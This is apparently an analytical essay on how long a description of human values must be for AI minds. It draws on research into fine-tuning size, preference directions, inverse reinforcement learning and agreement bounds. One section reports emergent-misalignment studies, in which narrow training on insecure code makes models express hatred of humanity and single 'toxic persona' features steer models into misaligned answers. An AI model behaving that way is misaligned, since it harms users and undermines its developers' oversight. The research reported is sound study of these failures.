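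Human values seem closest to rule 54. People can predict one another fairly well and keep learning more about one another, so human judgements are unlike the output of a good pseudorandom generator. But people's judgements still surprise those who have known them for decades.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others worked through the intermediate rows. As computing power grew, the first kind seemed to learn increasingly elaborate rules about moving patterns and their collisions, so their epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, the second kind did better and the best description became much shorter, probably because these models had learned the simple rule and simulated the process by applying it repeatedly. This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that something complex to a weak mind can be simple to a strong one.

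But Finzi and colleagues call it an uncommon case. With natural data and realistic amounts of computing power, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. A more powerful mind would then usually have a longer model of human values and a smaller unexplained remainder. In an invented example, a weak observer might describe a large record of human judgements with a model of 1 million bits and 700 million bits of apparent noise. A strong observer might use a model of 50 million bits and 300 million bits of noise. The strong observer's total is about half as long, but its model of human values is fifty times as long.

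An observer's model can even be longer than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on murder mysteries. A reader must work out the murderer's name from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer before writing them. Similarly, a mind that sees only what people do has to infer motives that those people didn't need to infer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports a small version of this problem, in which a model had to predict an automaton's output with some starting cells hidden. The computing power needed to reach the best predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

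Data can be much less complex to a model that also has access to the process that generated it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a simulator of financial crises. A model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn about forced sales, disappearing buyers and rising volatility. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply. For human values, a genome would be part of the corresponding code, but the mind would also need enough computing power to run the simulation.

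Epiplexity has a weakness as a measure of a value specification because it averages over the data. A rule of 1,000 bits that saves one bit each time it applies is worth including only if it applies more than 1,000 times. The shortest description may therefore leave out a distinction that rarely comes up, even if people care about it a lot. Epiplexity is also hard to estimate. One method that Finzi and colleagues use adds up how far a model's prediction error during training exceeds its final error. They call this method heuristic, and its estimates are typically several times higher than those of a more rigorous method. Nobody has used either method to measure human values.

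### What extra intelligence can and cannot compress

Greater intelligence is most useful for the parts of a value specification that follow from other parts. For example, a fire inspector who knows little engineering needs a thick book of rules about doors, stairs and cladding. An engineer who can simulate how a fire would spread could work from a statement of what the rules are for and how much expense and inconvenience people would accept for greater safety. The engineer can derive most of the rules from that statement, and can also handle buildings that the rule writers never imagined.

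Reflection might allow a much shorter description of human values. A mind with enough computing power could work from a short procedure for reflection, while a weaker mind would need at least part of the long list of judgements the procedure generates. This is probably the best argument that human values are simpler to a superintelligence, but it requires someone to state the procedure correctly.

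Intelligence can't remove the complexity that comes from accidents. Bennett calls some features of a genome "frozen accidents", meaning evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different. He thinks they take up at least several per cent of a genome's coding capacity. Even 2 per cent of the human genome's 6 billion bits would be 120 million bits. If 1 per cent of those bits independently affected what people want, they would contribute 1.2 million bits, and cultural history would add more. A superintelligence would have to learn these details from observation, like other facts about humans that could have been otherwise.

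Using more computation to shorten a specification also makes it harder for people to check. Anyone can read a list of judgements and object to the bad ones. But if a short procedure takes a superintelligence to run, it may contain an error that nobody can see in its text, and people would have to rely on the superintelligence to tell them what the procedure implies.

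## What trained models show about shorter descriptions

Researchers can't run experiments on a superintelligence, but they can measure how much they have to add to a trained language model to get a particular behaviour. If a small addition is enough, the behaviour has low conditional complexity given that model. Each measurement is an upper bound, because a smaller addition might have worked. Researchers can repeat the measurements on models of different sizes to check whether descriptions get shorter as models improve.

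### Larger models need smaller additions

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, investigated how few numbers they could train instead. They froze the pretrained parameters θ₀ and trained a short list v of d numbers. A fixed random projection P then spread the effect of v over the whole model:

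θ = θ₀ + P(v).

Anyone who has the pretrained model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from d numbers and the random seed that generates P. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning's score. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5 per cent.

One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-Base needed 1,608 numbers for this, the larger BERT-Large needed 1,037, and RoBERTa-Large needed 207. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 828 bytes. These figures make the task look slightly easier than it is, because guessing on yes-or-no questions already gets about half of them right.

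The same trend appeared across more than a dozen models, but those models also differed in their training. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore pretrained one model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although the model's size never changed and pretraining did not use the data for those tasks. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge, and not just its capacity, shortens the description of a new task.

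The form of the training examples also seems to matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applies the same idea to models trained on worked solutions to maths problems, and concludes that they need fewer trained parameters to learn from effective ways of writing out the reasoning.

### Program length given a model

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure a description, since a behaviour might be easier to specify with a prompt or a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all these methods on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as

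C(T_δ | θ) = min { |p| : program p, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

This is close to conditional complexity, except that the program has to reach an average score δ rather than output one exact string. In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any data it uses, and standard Python libraries don't count towards its length. The script can contain a prompt, training examples compressed with the model's own predictions, or the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model. Prompts worked best for very short programs, compressed examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for long ones.

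The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without an added program, they solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that compares a translation with a human one.

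Further improvement required much longer programs. A program of up to about 1.2 million bits, the size of an image file, raised the largest model to 78.4 per cent on the maths problems, and longer programs hardly helped. SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, so the last improvements presumably came from replacing all its weights. If human values behaved similarly, a short addition to a model might produce good judgement in most cases, while the remaining cases might require a far longer one.

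Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 at different stages of training. With random parameters, it never solved more than 1.1 per cent of the maths problems, whatever they added. After pretraining, it could solve 67.6 per cent, but this took about 5 million bits. After post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, because post-training had already put the missing information into the model's parameters. The post-training data included training problems for the maths and instruction-following tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect.

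The experiments don't show how much information the model contributes, because nobody can estimate the length of the shortest program that would solve the tasks without it. The tasks also have clear scores, whereas a value specification would need some way to score answers about what people would want on reflection. Like epiplexity, an average score can miss rare but important cases.

### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

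The smallest additions so far come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem and receives a reward when it succeeds. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a version of the Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K. They used an adapter called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

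Here U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and describe its strongest directions, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u need training, and all the layers can share them. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent.

Part of this gain may depend on how one tests the untrained model. In another set of experiments, Morris and colleagues use a baseline from earlier work, in which the same model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training. It scores 91.8 per cent after they train 13 parameters. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six sets of maths problems, including competition questions, the average score rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 per cent with 13 parameters trained, 53.2 per cent with 196 and 55.2 per cent with all 7.6 billion.

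Morris and colleagues found that larger models again needed fewer added parameters to get within 5 per cent of the best result. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters may learn many tasks with just a handful of added ones. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data already contained similar problems.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a course in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the numbers would work like a short instruction to someone who already knows how to do the job.

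The final description is also much shorter than the feedback that produced it. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds, or 90,000 attempts. Each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so the experimenters supplied up to 90,000 bits of feedback to find a 208-bit setting. Much of that feedback was probably redundant, but a short description can still take a lot of evidence to find.

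Learning from written solutions instead of rewards took more added parameters, and with 13 the model reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution contains many irrelevant details, and the model can't tell which ones to ignore. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model learned from 1,000 written solutions with an adapter less than 0.03 per cent of its size, which could still be millions of parameters. Learning human values may be more like imitation, because people can offer many examples of good conduct but have no automatic checker that rewards only the right outcomes.

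### Preferences as directions

Some researchers have looked for similarly short descriptions of what people prefer. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights for those numbers. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single score, which might measure how formal or friendly the text is.

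Developers already use such a direction in a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that the ones people prefer tend to score higher. The last step of many reward models is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is the list of activations for answer y to prompt x. Once φ is available, the direction w is all that remains to specify. A small model might have 2,048 activations, so w would take about 4 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

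In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first direction alone did about as well as a scoring direction trained in the usual way, with an overall accuracy of 73.5 per cent against 73.3 on one benchmark.

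But the single direction usually used for scoring missed a lot. When people judged answers on humour, it agreed with them 69 per cent of the time, while the tenth principal component agreed 96 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the components, because Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 for each quality after seeing the results. In a fairer test, the system used five examples of each quality to weight the 100 components. Its overall accuracy on five such qualities was 90 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the usual method. Using more than about 100 components gave no further improvement.

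These results might mean that the preferences in the data vary along about 100 important dimensions. But 100 numbers wouldn't be enough to describe the preferences this way, because each component is a list of 2,048 numbers and is useless without φ. In the main experiments, φ came from models already trained to predict preferences. The method also worked with an ordinary assistant model, but less well.

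Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports an even smaller number, four components. He compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a version its developers had tuned to be a helpful assistant. He ran both on 80 pairs of good and bad answers, copied the activations of one layer from the tuned model into the original, and measured how far the original moved towards the good answers. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Copying only the four main components of a middle layer's activations worked as well as copying all of them.

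The values of the four components came from running the entire tuned model on each text, so the components alone are not a short description of helpfulness. The experiment shows that a few components can capture the difference between the models, but it doesn't measure how much computation or knowledge goes into producing their values. Chaudhury also acknowledges that he tested only one pair of models on part of one dataset.

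*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes choices using named qualities such as conciseness, clarity and depth. Fifteen such dimensions explained 53 per cent of the variation between wines but only 14.4 per cent of the variation between language-model answers. Some of the unexplained variation may be in things that nobody cares about, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a dozen or so labels capture what matters when people choose between answers.

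### Misalignment from a single direction

The most dramatic evidence for short descriptions is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, some models trained on code with hidden security flaws express hatred or a wish to harm humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features inside the model, which are directions that a separate program finds by breaking the activations into simpler parts. Strengthening one feature was the most effective way to make the original model misaligned. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated that feature most strongly, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona".

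Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting single features returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The models had apparently learned a general idea of a bad character from fiction and other writing, and fine-tuning only had to strengthen it.

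*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares a model that is bad in general with one that gives bad answers only on the topic of its training. The experimenters had to add a penalty during training to get the narrow model. The general model fitted the training data better and held up better under disturbances. For these models, being bad in general was apparently simpler to learn than being bad on one subject, which would explain why such a narrow lesson spreads so widely.

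Other results complicate the picture of a single switch. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they trained a small adapter, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they updated all the parameters on the same data. They propose that the general bad character is a useful shortcut for a small adapter, while a full update has enough capacity to learn the narrow task directly.

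Steering could also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on harmful medical advice, which without steering made about 24 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Steering the model away from the misaligned direction during this training raised the rate to about 50 per cent, a result that held up in three separate runs. They describe the bad character as structured and partly shared between models, rather than as one universal axis.

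These experiments matter for the size argument because a short addition tends to select whatever is already simple in the model's concept language, which may differ from what the trainer intended. The insecure-code experiments show that a harmful general lesson can be simple for a model. With some training data, the simplest lesson may well be "be good", as an AI's developers might hope.

### The elephant objection

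*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites the work by Luo and by Chaudhury as evidence that human values have few dimensions. It estimates that learning values with 1,000 dimensions could take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that having only ten dimensions would reduce this number about 200-fold. A commenter on the essay cites emergent misalignment as further evidence. The commenter suggests that if one or a few directions control whether a model behaves well, its understanding of morality must occupy a very small part of its internal space.

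Another commenter replies that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but we could not explain elephants to an alien who has never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number. The number would mean something only to a mind that already had the concept. Similarly, the direction for "good" shows how the model rates something on a scale it has already learned, but the numbers in that direction "don't describe goodness". They depend on everything else the model has learned.

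The objection also applies to the 200-fold saving. The estimate assumes that the learner already has the ten features and only needs to learn how much weight people give each one. A mind without those features would first have to acquire them, which could take far more data than learning the weights.

This objection is strong, and it agrees with the inequality for conditional complexity, which implies that a model needing only a short addition must already contain nearly all of the longer description. The transplant experiment by Drake and Eberstadt shows how much depends on the receiving model. They took the misaligned direction from one model and added it to another, which raised misaligned answers to 2.83 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for a random direction. But the two models had the same pretraining, so they shared most of their concepts. In a model with unrelated parameters,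 the same numbers would point in an arbitrary direction.

The first commenter accepts most of this but points out that the model has a limited size. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. It contains a decent approximation of human ideas about goodness, along with grammar, geography, programming and much else. Some description of that approximation must therefore fit in 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, and the shortest one is probably much smaller.

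The reply works as an upper bound, and it improves on Dearnaley's estimates because it comes from a working system instead of imagined textbooks. Eight gigabytes falls inside his range of 100 megabytes to a terabyte. The weak point is the phrase "decent approximation", because the bound applies to the model's version of goodness, including any mistakes in it. A model a quarter of the size would give a bound a quarter as large, but its version would probably be worse. We would like to know how the necessary length grows with the accuracy we demand, as the program-length experiments measured for maths and translation.

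The commenter would also like to know what fraction of a model's weights deals with goodness. That would be a better estimate than the size of the whole model, but it is hard to tell which weights to count. The concept of cruelty, for example, depends on concepts of pain, intention and power, which the model also uses to follow a novel or a news report. The commenter informally guesses that fewer than ten principal components would explain a very large part of the variation in people's moral rankings. Existing measurements suggest that this is too low. For judgements about ownership, which are only a small part of morality, *Who Owns That?* (2026) finds that 18 components are needed to explain 80 per cent of the variation between human participants.

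### Values written in English

AI companies already write down how they want their models to behave, and these documents depend on the reader in the same way. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that is about 23,000 words long. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is also tens of thousands of words long. At about one bit per character, Anthropic's constitution is around 130,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes, which is about 1/6,000 of Dearnaley's low estimate.

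The documents can be so short because they rely mostly on words whose meaning the reader already knows. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest, avoid serious harm and show good judgement. It doesn't give "good" or "ethical" a special definition, and says that it generally intends such words to have their ordinary meaning. The Model Spec adds examples of better and worse answers, but a reader has to understand why one answer is better to apply the examples to a new case. Someone who knew English grammar but nothing about people could memorise either document and still not know what counts as harm.

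Both documents describe how an AI system should behave when it works for people, which is a narrower subject than how to rank all possible futures. Neither is a value specification or is presented as one. They also leave hard cases to the model's judgement, so two models with slightly different concepts of fairness could reach different decisions from the same sentence. A longer document could settle some of these cases in advance, but the meaning of each added sentence would also depend on the reader's concepts.

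### Whether large models share concepts

A short description written for one mind would be more useful if other capable minds had the same concepts. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, says that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data, and that they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as most similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was still only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

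In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that the similarity scores commonly used to measure this agreement go up when networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have not become more alike. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, although models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. That may be enough to match up many everyday concepts, but it provides little evidence about whether models would agree on unfamiliar moral cases, where there are no captions to compare.

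Agreement between models would also help people only if the concepts the models shared included human ones. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and language models relate emotions to features of a situation, such as how much effort it takes and who is responsible. In both groups, a few components explained more than half of the variation. The most important difference was in the second component, which depended mainly on effort for people and on responsibility for models. The first few components also explained more of the variation for models than for people.

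The same pattern appeared in the study of ownership, where 14 components accounted for 80 per cent of the variation between models, while 18 were needed for people. Some of the extra human variation may come from carelessness or misunderstanding rather than from finer moral distinctions. But some could be real disagreement about who owns what, in which case the models' description would be shorter partly because it leaves out differences that matter to people.

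## How much guidance a capable mind would still need

A mind with a short description of human values will also have short descriptions of many other goals. People who want it to adopt human values must therefore help it distinguish them from other goals that fit the same training evidence but lead to different outcomes. Guidance bits measure how much information people still have to supply. The size argument relies on the assumption that this number falls as the description gets shorter, which is only partly true.

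### Rival goals get shorter too

Suppose a mind prefers simple goals and gives any goal with a description of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. No real AI follows this rule exactly, although the models that turned bad in general after narrow training suggest that training does favour simpler lessons. Let L_V be the length of human values V in the mind's encoding and L_G the length of a rival goal G. After the mind sees evidence E, the odds between the two are

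P(V|E) / P(G|E) = 2^(L_G − L_V) × P(E|V) / P(E|G).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two lengths. In an invented example, a weak mind needs 1,000,100 bits to describe human values and 1,000,000 to describe the rival. The gap is 100 bits, so the evidence must favour human values by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1, to make the two goals equally probable. A stronger mind might need only 200 bits for human values and 100 for the rival. Its description of human values is about 5,000 times shorter, but the gap is still 100 bits, so the evidence must be just as strong.

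| Mind | Human values | Rival goal | Gap | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000,100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 |
| Strong, shortens both equally | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 |
| Strong, shortens values more | 200 | 190 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Strong, has values almost ready-made | 200 | 300 | −100 | None |

The gap narrows when the mind already has a concept for whatever separates the two goals. A rival goal that matches human values but leaves out the desire for variety is shorter than human values by the length of the missing part. A mind that knows nothing about boredom might need 100,000 bits for that part, while a mind that has read a lot of novels might need 15. If the two goals differ over accidents of human history that the mind has never observed, extra intelligence won't shorten the description of the difference. Natural latents could also help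 if human values correspond to one and the rival doesn't.

The most worrying rivals are made up of human concepts. "What people want", "what people say they want" and "what makes people press the approve button" all rely on the same knowledge of people. A mind that learns enough to describe one of these more briefly will be able to shorten its descriptions of the others by about as much.

Evidence can close a gap of 100 bits quickly if the two goals often disagree. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions about their values correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the rival goal implies the opposite answer to each question. Each answer then favours human values by about 6.5 bits on average, so about 16 answers are enough. If the rival goal disagrees in only one case in a million, someone choosing questions at random will need about 16 million. If it disagrees only about situations that nobody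 can yet describe, asking more questions will not close the gap.

A shorter description greatly lowers the maximum amount of guidance that people might have to give. By Kraft's inequality, the starting weights of all goals add up to at most 1. Human values with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ therefore need at most 200 bits of evidence to match the combined weight of all their rivals, provided that the evidence counts against every rival. For the weak mind, the limit is 1,000,100 bits. Even with the shorter description, this particular rival still requires 100 bits.

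### Splitting behaviour into wants and plans

An AI might get guidance by watching what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from someone's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour does not determine the reward function, even for an AI that prefers simple explanations.

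They assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. It can predict her perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. A planner p is whatever turns a reward R into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes. The AI has to find a planner and a reward such that

p(R) = π.

A person's policy π cannot rule out any reward by itself, because every reward passes this test when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

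Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but here some very simple explanations are absurd. For example, a chess player who is trying to win might overlook a threat and lose her queen. The first row of the table gives the intended explanation of her moves, and the other rows give explanations that predict exactly the same moves.

| Split | What she wants | How she chooses |
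|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To win | Looks a few moves ahead and misses some threats |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Plays her usual moves whatever she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the action she wants most |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the action she wants least |
| (−p, −R) | To lose | Plans as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants |

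Here R_π gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and p_g is a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign in front of a planner means the planner negates every reward, so two minus signs cancel.

The three middle rows are the degenerate splits. They are simple because a short program can build them from any other split. It applies the planner to the reward, which gives π, and then wraps π in one of the forms above. If these operations add at most c bits, then for every split (p, R) that fits the behaviour,

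K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the other two. So all three are within c bits of the simplest possible split. By a similar argument, the intended split and its double negative in the last row differ in length by at most c bits. An AI that chose the last row and tried to help the chess player would help her lose. Mindermann and Armstrong also extend their results to measures that charge for running time, such as Levin's Kt, so limiting the AI's computation doesn't remove the problem.

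Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended split is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased each decision is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A split that treats this as a bias would have to include its size for each product and person. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. They add that people have long looked for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour without finding one.

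These reasons show that the intended split is complex, but the policy is complex too. The intended split might be the shortest way to produce the policy, if brains really do contain something like wants and a planning process. The degenerate splits would then be slightly longer, because they have to generate the policy and then turn it into a split. The same construction works in physics, where one can always replace the laws of nature and a simple initial state with an enormous list of everything that happens. Physicists still rely on simplicity, but they mainly want predictions, and both versions predict the same observations. An AI that acts on a reward function needs the correct split as well as correct predictions.

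All of this depends on the language used to measure length. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that a tailor-made language, like Müller's machine, could make the intended split far shorter than any other, and they exclude such languages by requiring c to be small. A superintelligence trained on human writing might have a very short code for the intended split, but it could presumably also put a minus sign in front of something, so its code for the double negative would be at most c bits longer. With c = 20, the intended split could be favored over the double negative by at most about a million to one, and a thousandfold increase in memory would not raise that limit.

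Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are likely. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. In an appendix, they describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She might want his money and have worked out that he probably has weaker cards. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it estimates the cards or analyses Bob's behaviour, but even that requires an assumption about what the parts of the algorithm mean.

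Ruling out the degenerate splits one by one is unpromising. Excluding three of them by name takes only about two bits, but two of them could then be combined into a new one, in which a person wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants exactly whatever she does. A general rule would be better, such as "use the split that people would endorse". This rule is long if it has to include an explanation of how people interpret each other, but short for a language model that has read millions of descriptions of people's motives. The model would have learned the normative assumptions as facts about how people talk. It would still need an instruction to adopt them, and a way to decide between people who disagree about what someone really wants.

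Another response is to keep every reward compatible with an expert's behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes recent work that estimates this set. An AI that knew the set could at least avoid actions that were terrible under some of these rewards. But the set is useful only if one assumes something about the expert's rationality, because otherwise it contains every reward, including the negative of the right one.

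### How many demonstrations values might take

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the essay that attributes simple motives to narrow channels in the brain, makes a more hopeful argument about learning from behaviour. Its estimates use a theorem from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Abbeel and Ng wanted to teach a machine tasks such as driving, which people can do even though they can't write down exactly how they trade off speed, safety and keeping to the middle lane.

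Abbeel and Ng assume that the programmer already knows a list of k features φ(s) that describe any situation s, such as whether the car has just hit something. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

and only the weights w are unknown. Rewards t steps in the future count for γᵗ as much as immediate ones, so γ = 0.9 makes the learner care about roughly the next 10 steps and γ = 0.99 about the next 100.

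The learner starts with an arbitrary policy and guesses the reward on which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It works out the best policy for the guessed reward, adds it to its collection, and guesses again. It stops when no reward lets the expert beat the whole collection by more than a small margin ε. By then, some mixture of its policies has nearly the same long-run feature totals as the expert, and so earns nearly the same reward whatever weights the true reward gives those features. The learner may never discover those weights.

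To match the expert to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations. The k in front appears because errors in the feature totals add up. With more features, the learner has to estimate each total more accurately, and accuracy improves only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The logarithm allows for the chance that at least one of the k estimates is badly wrong. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the essay, the results are:

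| Time horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing 1,000 features to 10 saves a factor of about 177, close to the essay's figure of 200. The essay concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn this way, but low-dimensional ones might be learnable.

The absolute numbers greatly overstate the difficulty. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but in the theorem ε is a difference in total reward, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of at most 0.1 per cent of that maximum. If we allow 10 per cent instead, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000, at either time horizon. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations,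 not a necessary one. A better method might need far fewer, so even a figure of 21 billion would not prove that learning complex values is hopeless.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the numbers. The elephant objection applies to the features, which somebody has to supply. The guarantee also covers only performance in the environment where the expert acted. If Abbeel and Ng's learner watches someone run a village, it can run that village about as well as she does, but the theorem doesn't cover what she would want if she could redesign the human body. The learner could do equally well in the village with either of two goals that agree about the village but disagree about the body.

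Abbeel and Ng do allow for an incomplete list of features. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the listed features, the learner does worse only in proportion to the largest difference between the two in any situation. This is reassuring for driving, but if the list omits something important, that difference could be very large, and a powerful AI might steer towards the situations where it is largest.

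The essay also interprets the inconsistency of human values as a hopeful sign, because it is what one would expect if evolution had passed motivation through a narrow channel and lost some detail on the way. Most people who worry about alignment treat the inconsistency as an obstacle. As a test, the essay suggests that if human values have about ten dimensions, a model that learns from pairwise comparisons should improve quickly at first and gain little after about 150 comparisons. That would be fairly easy to check, although a levelling-off might also mean that the comparisons covered only a few kinds of choice.

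A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* doubts that the genetic channel matters much, because any effective learning algorithm, including the brain's, already needs a strong preference for simple solutions. Like Wentworth, the commenter distinguishes the innate reward from the more complicated values that a person learns. The commenter thinks human values aren't particularly simple, but aren't large enough to use up the brain's spare capacity either. This view seems to fit the evidence about values and their generators better, and it suggests that ten features is an optimistic estimate.

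### The cost of reaching agreement

Instead of watching people, an AI could talk with them until both sides agreed. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this would take. His model has M tasks (M no longer stands for a mind) and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each task has a finite number D of possible states and an objective f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the task is to judge a medical treatment, the states might be the patient's possible conditions, and f might measure how acceptable the result is.

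The agents in Nayebi's model begin with different beliefs about which state is likely, and each has some private knowledge. Some earlier models of agreement assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in information. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect, and everyone rules out states that don't fit what they have heard. They agree when, on every task, every pair expects scores within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05, a doctor who expects a score of 0.80 agrees with an AI that expects 0.84 but not with one that expects 0.90.

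He proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The factor N² grows like the number of pairs that have to agree, and log(1/ε) is roughly the number of bits needed to state one score to the required accuracy. The factor M means that, in the hardest cases, agreeing about one task does nothing to help with the next.

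The agents in this proof can already compute anything instantly, reason perfectly and send messages without errors. Extra computing power can't help them because they lack information about one another's private beliefs, which thinking harder does not reveal. Nayebi's bound is therefore relevant to the size argument, because a superintelligence could draw more conclusions from each message than a human could, but in the worst case would have to exchange just as many bits.

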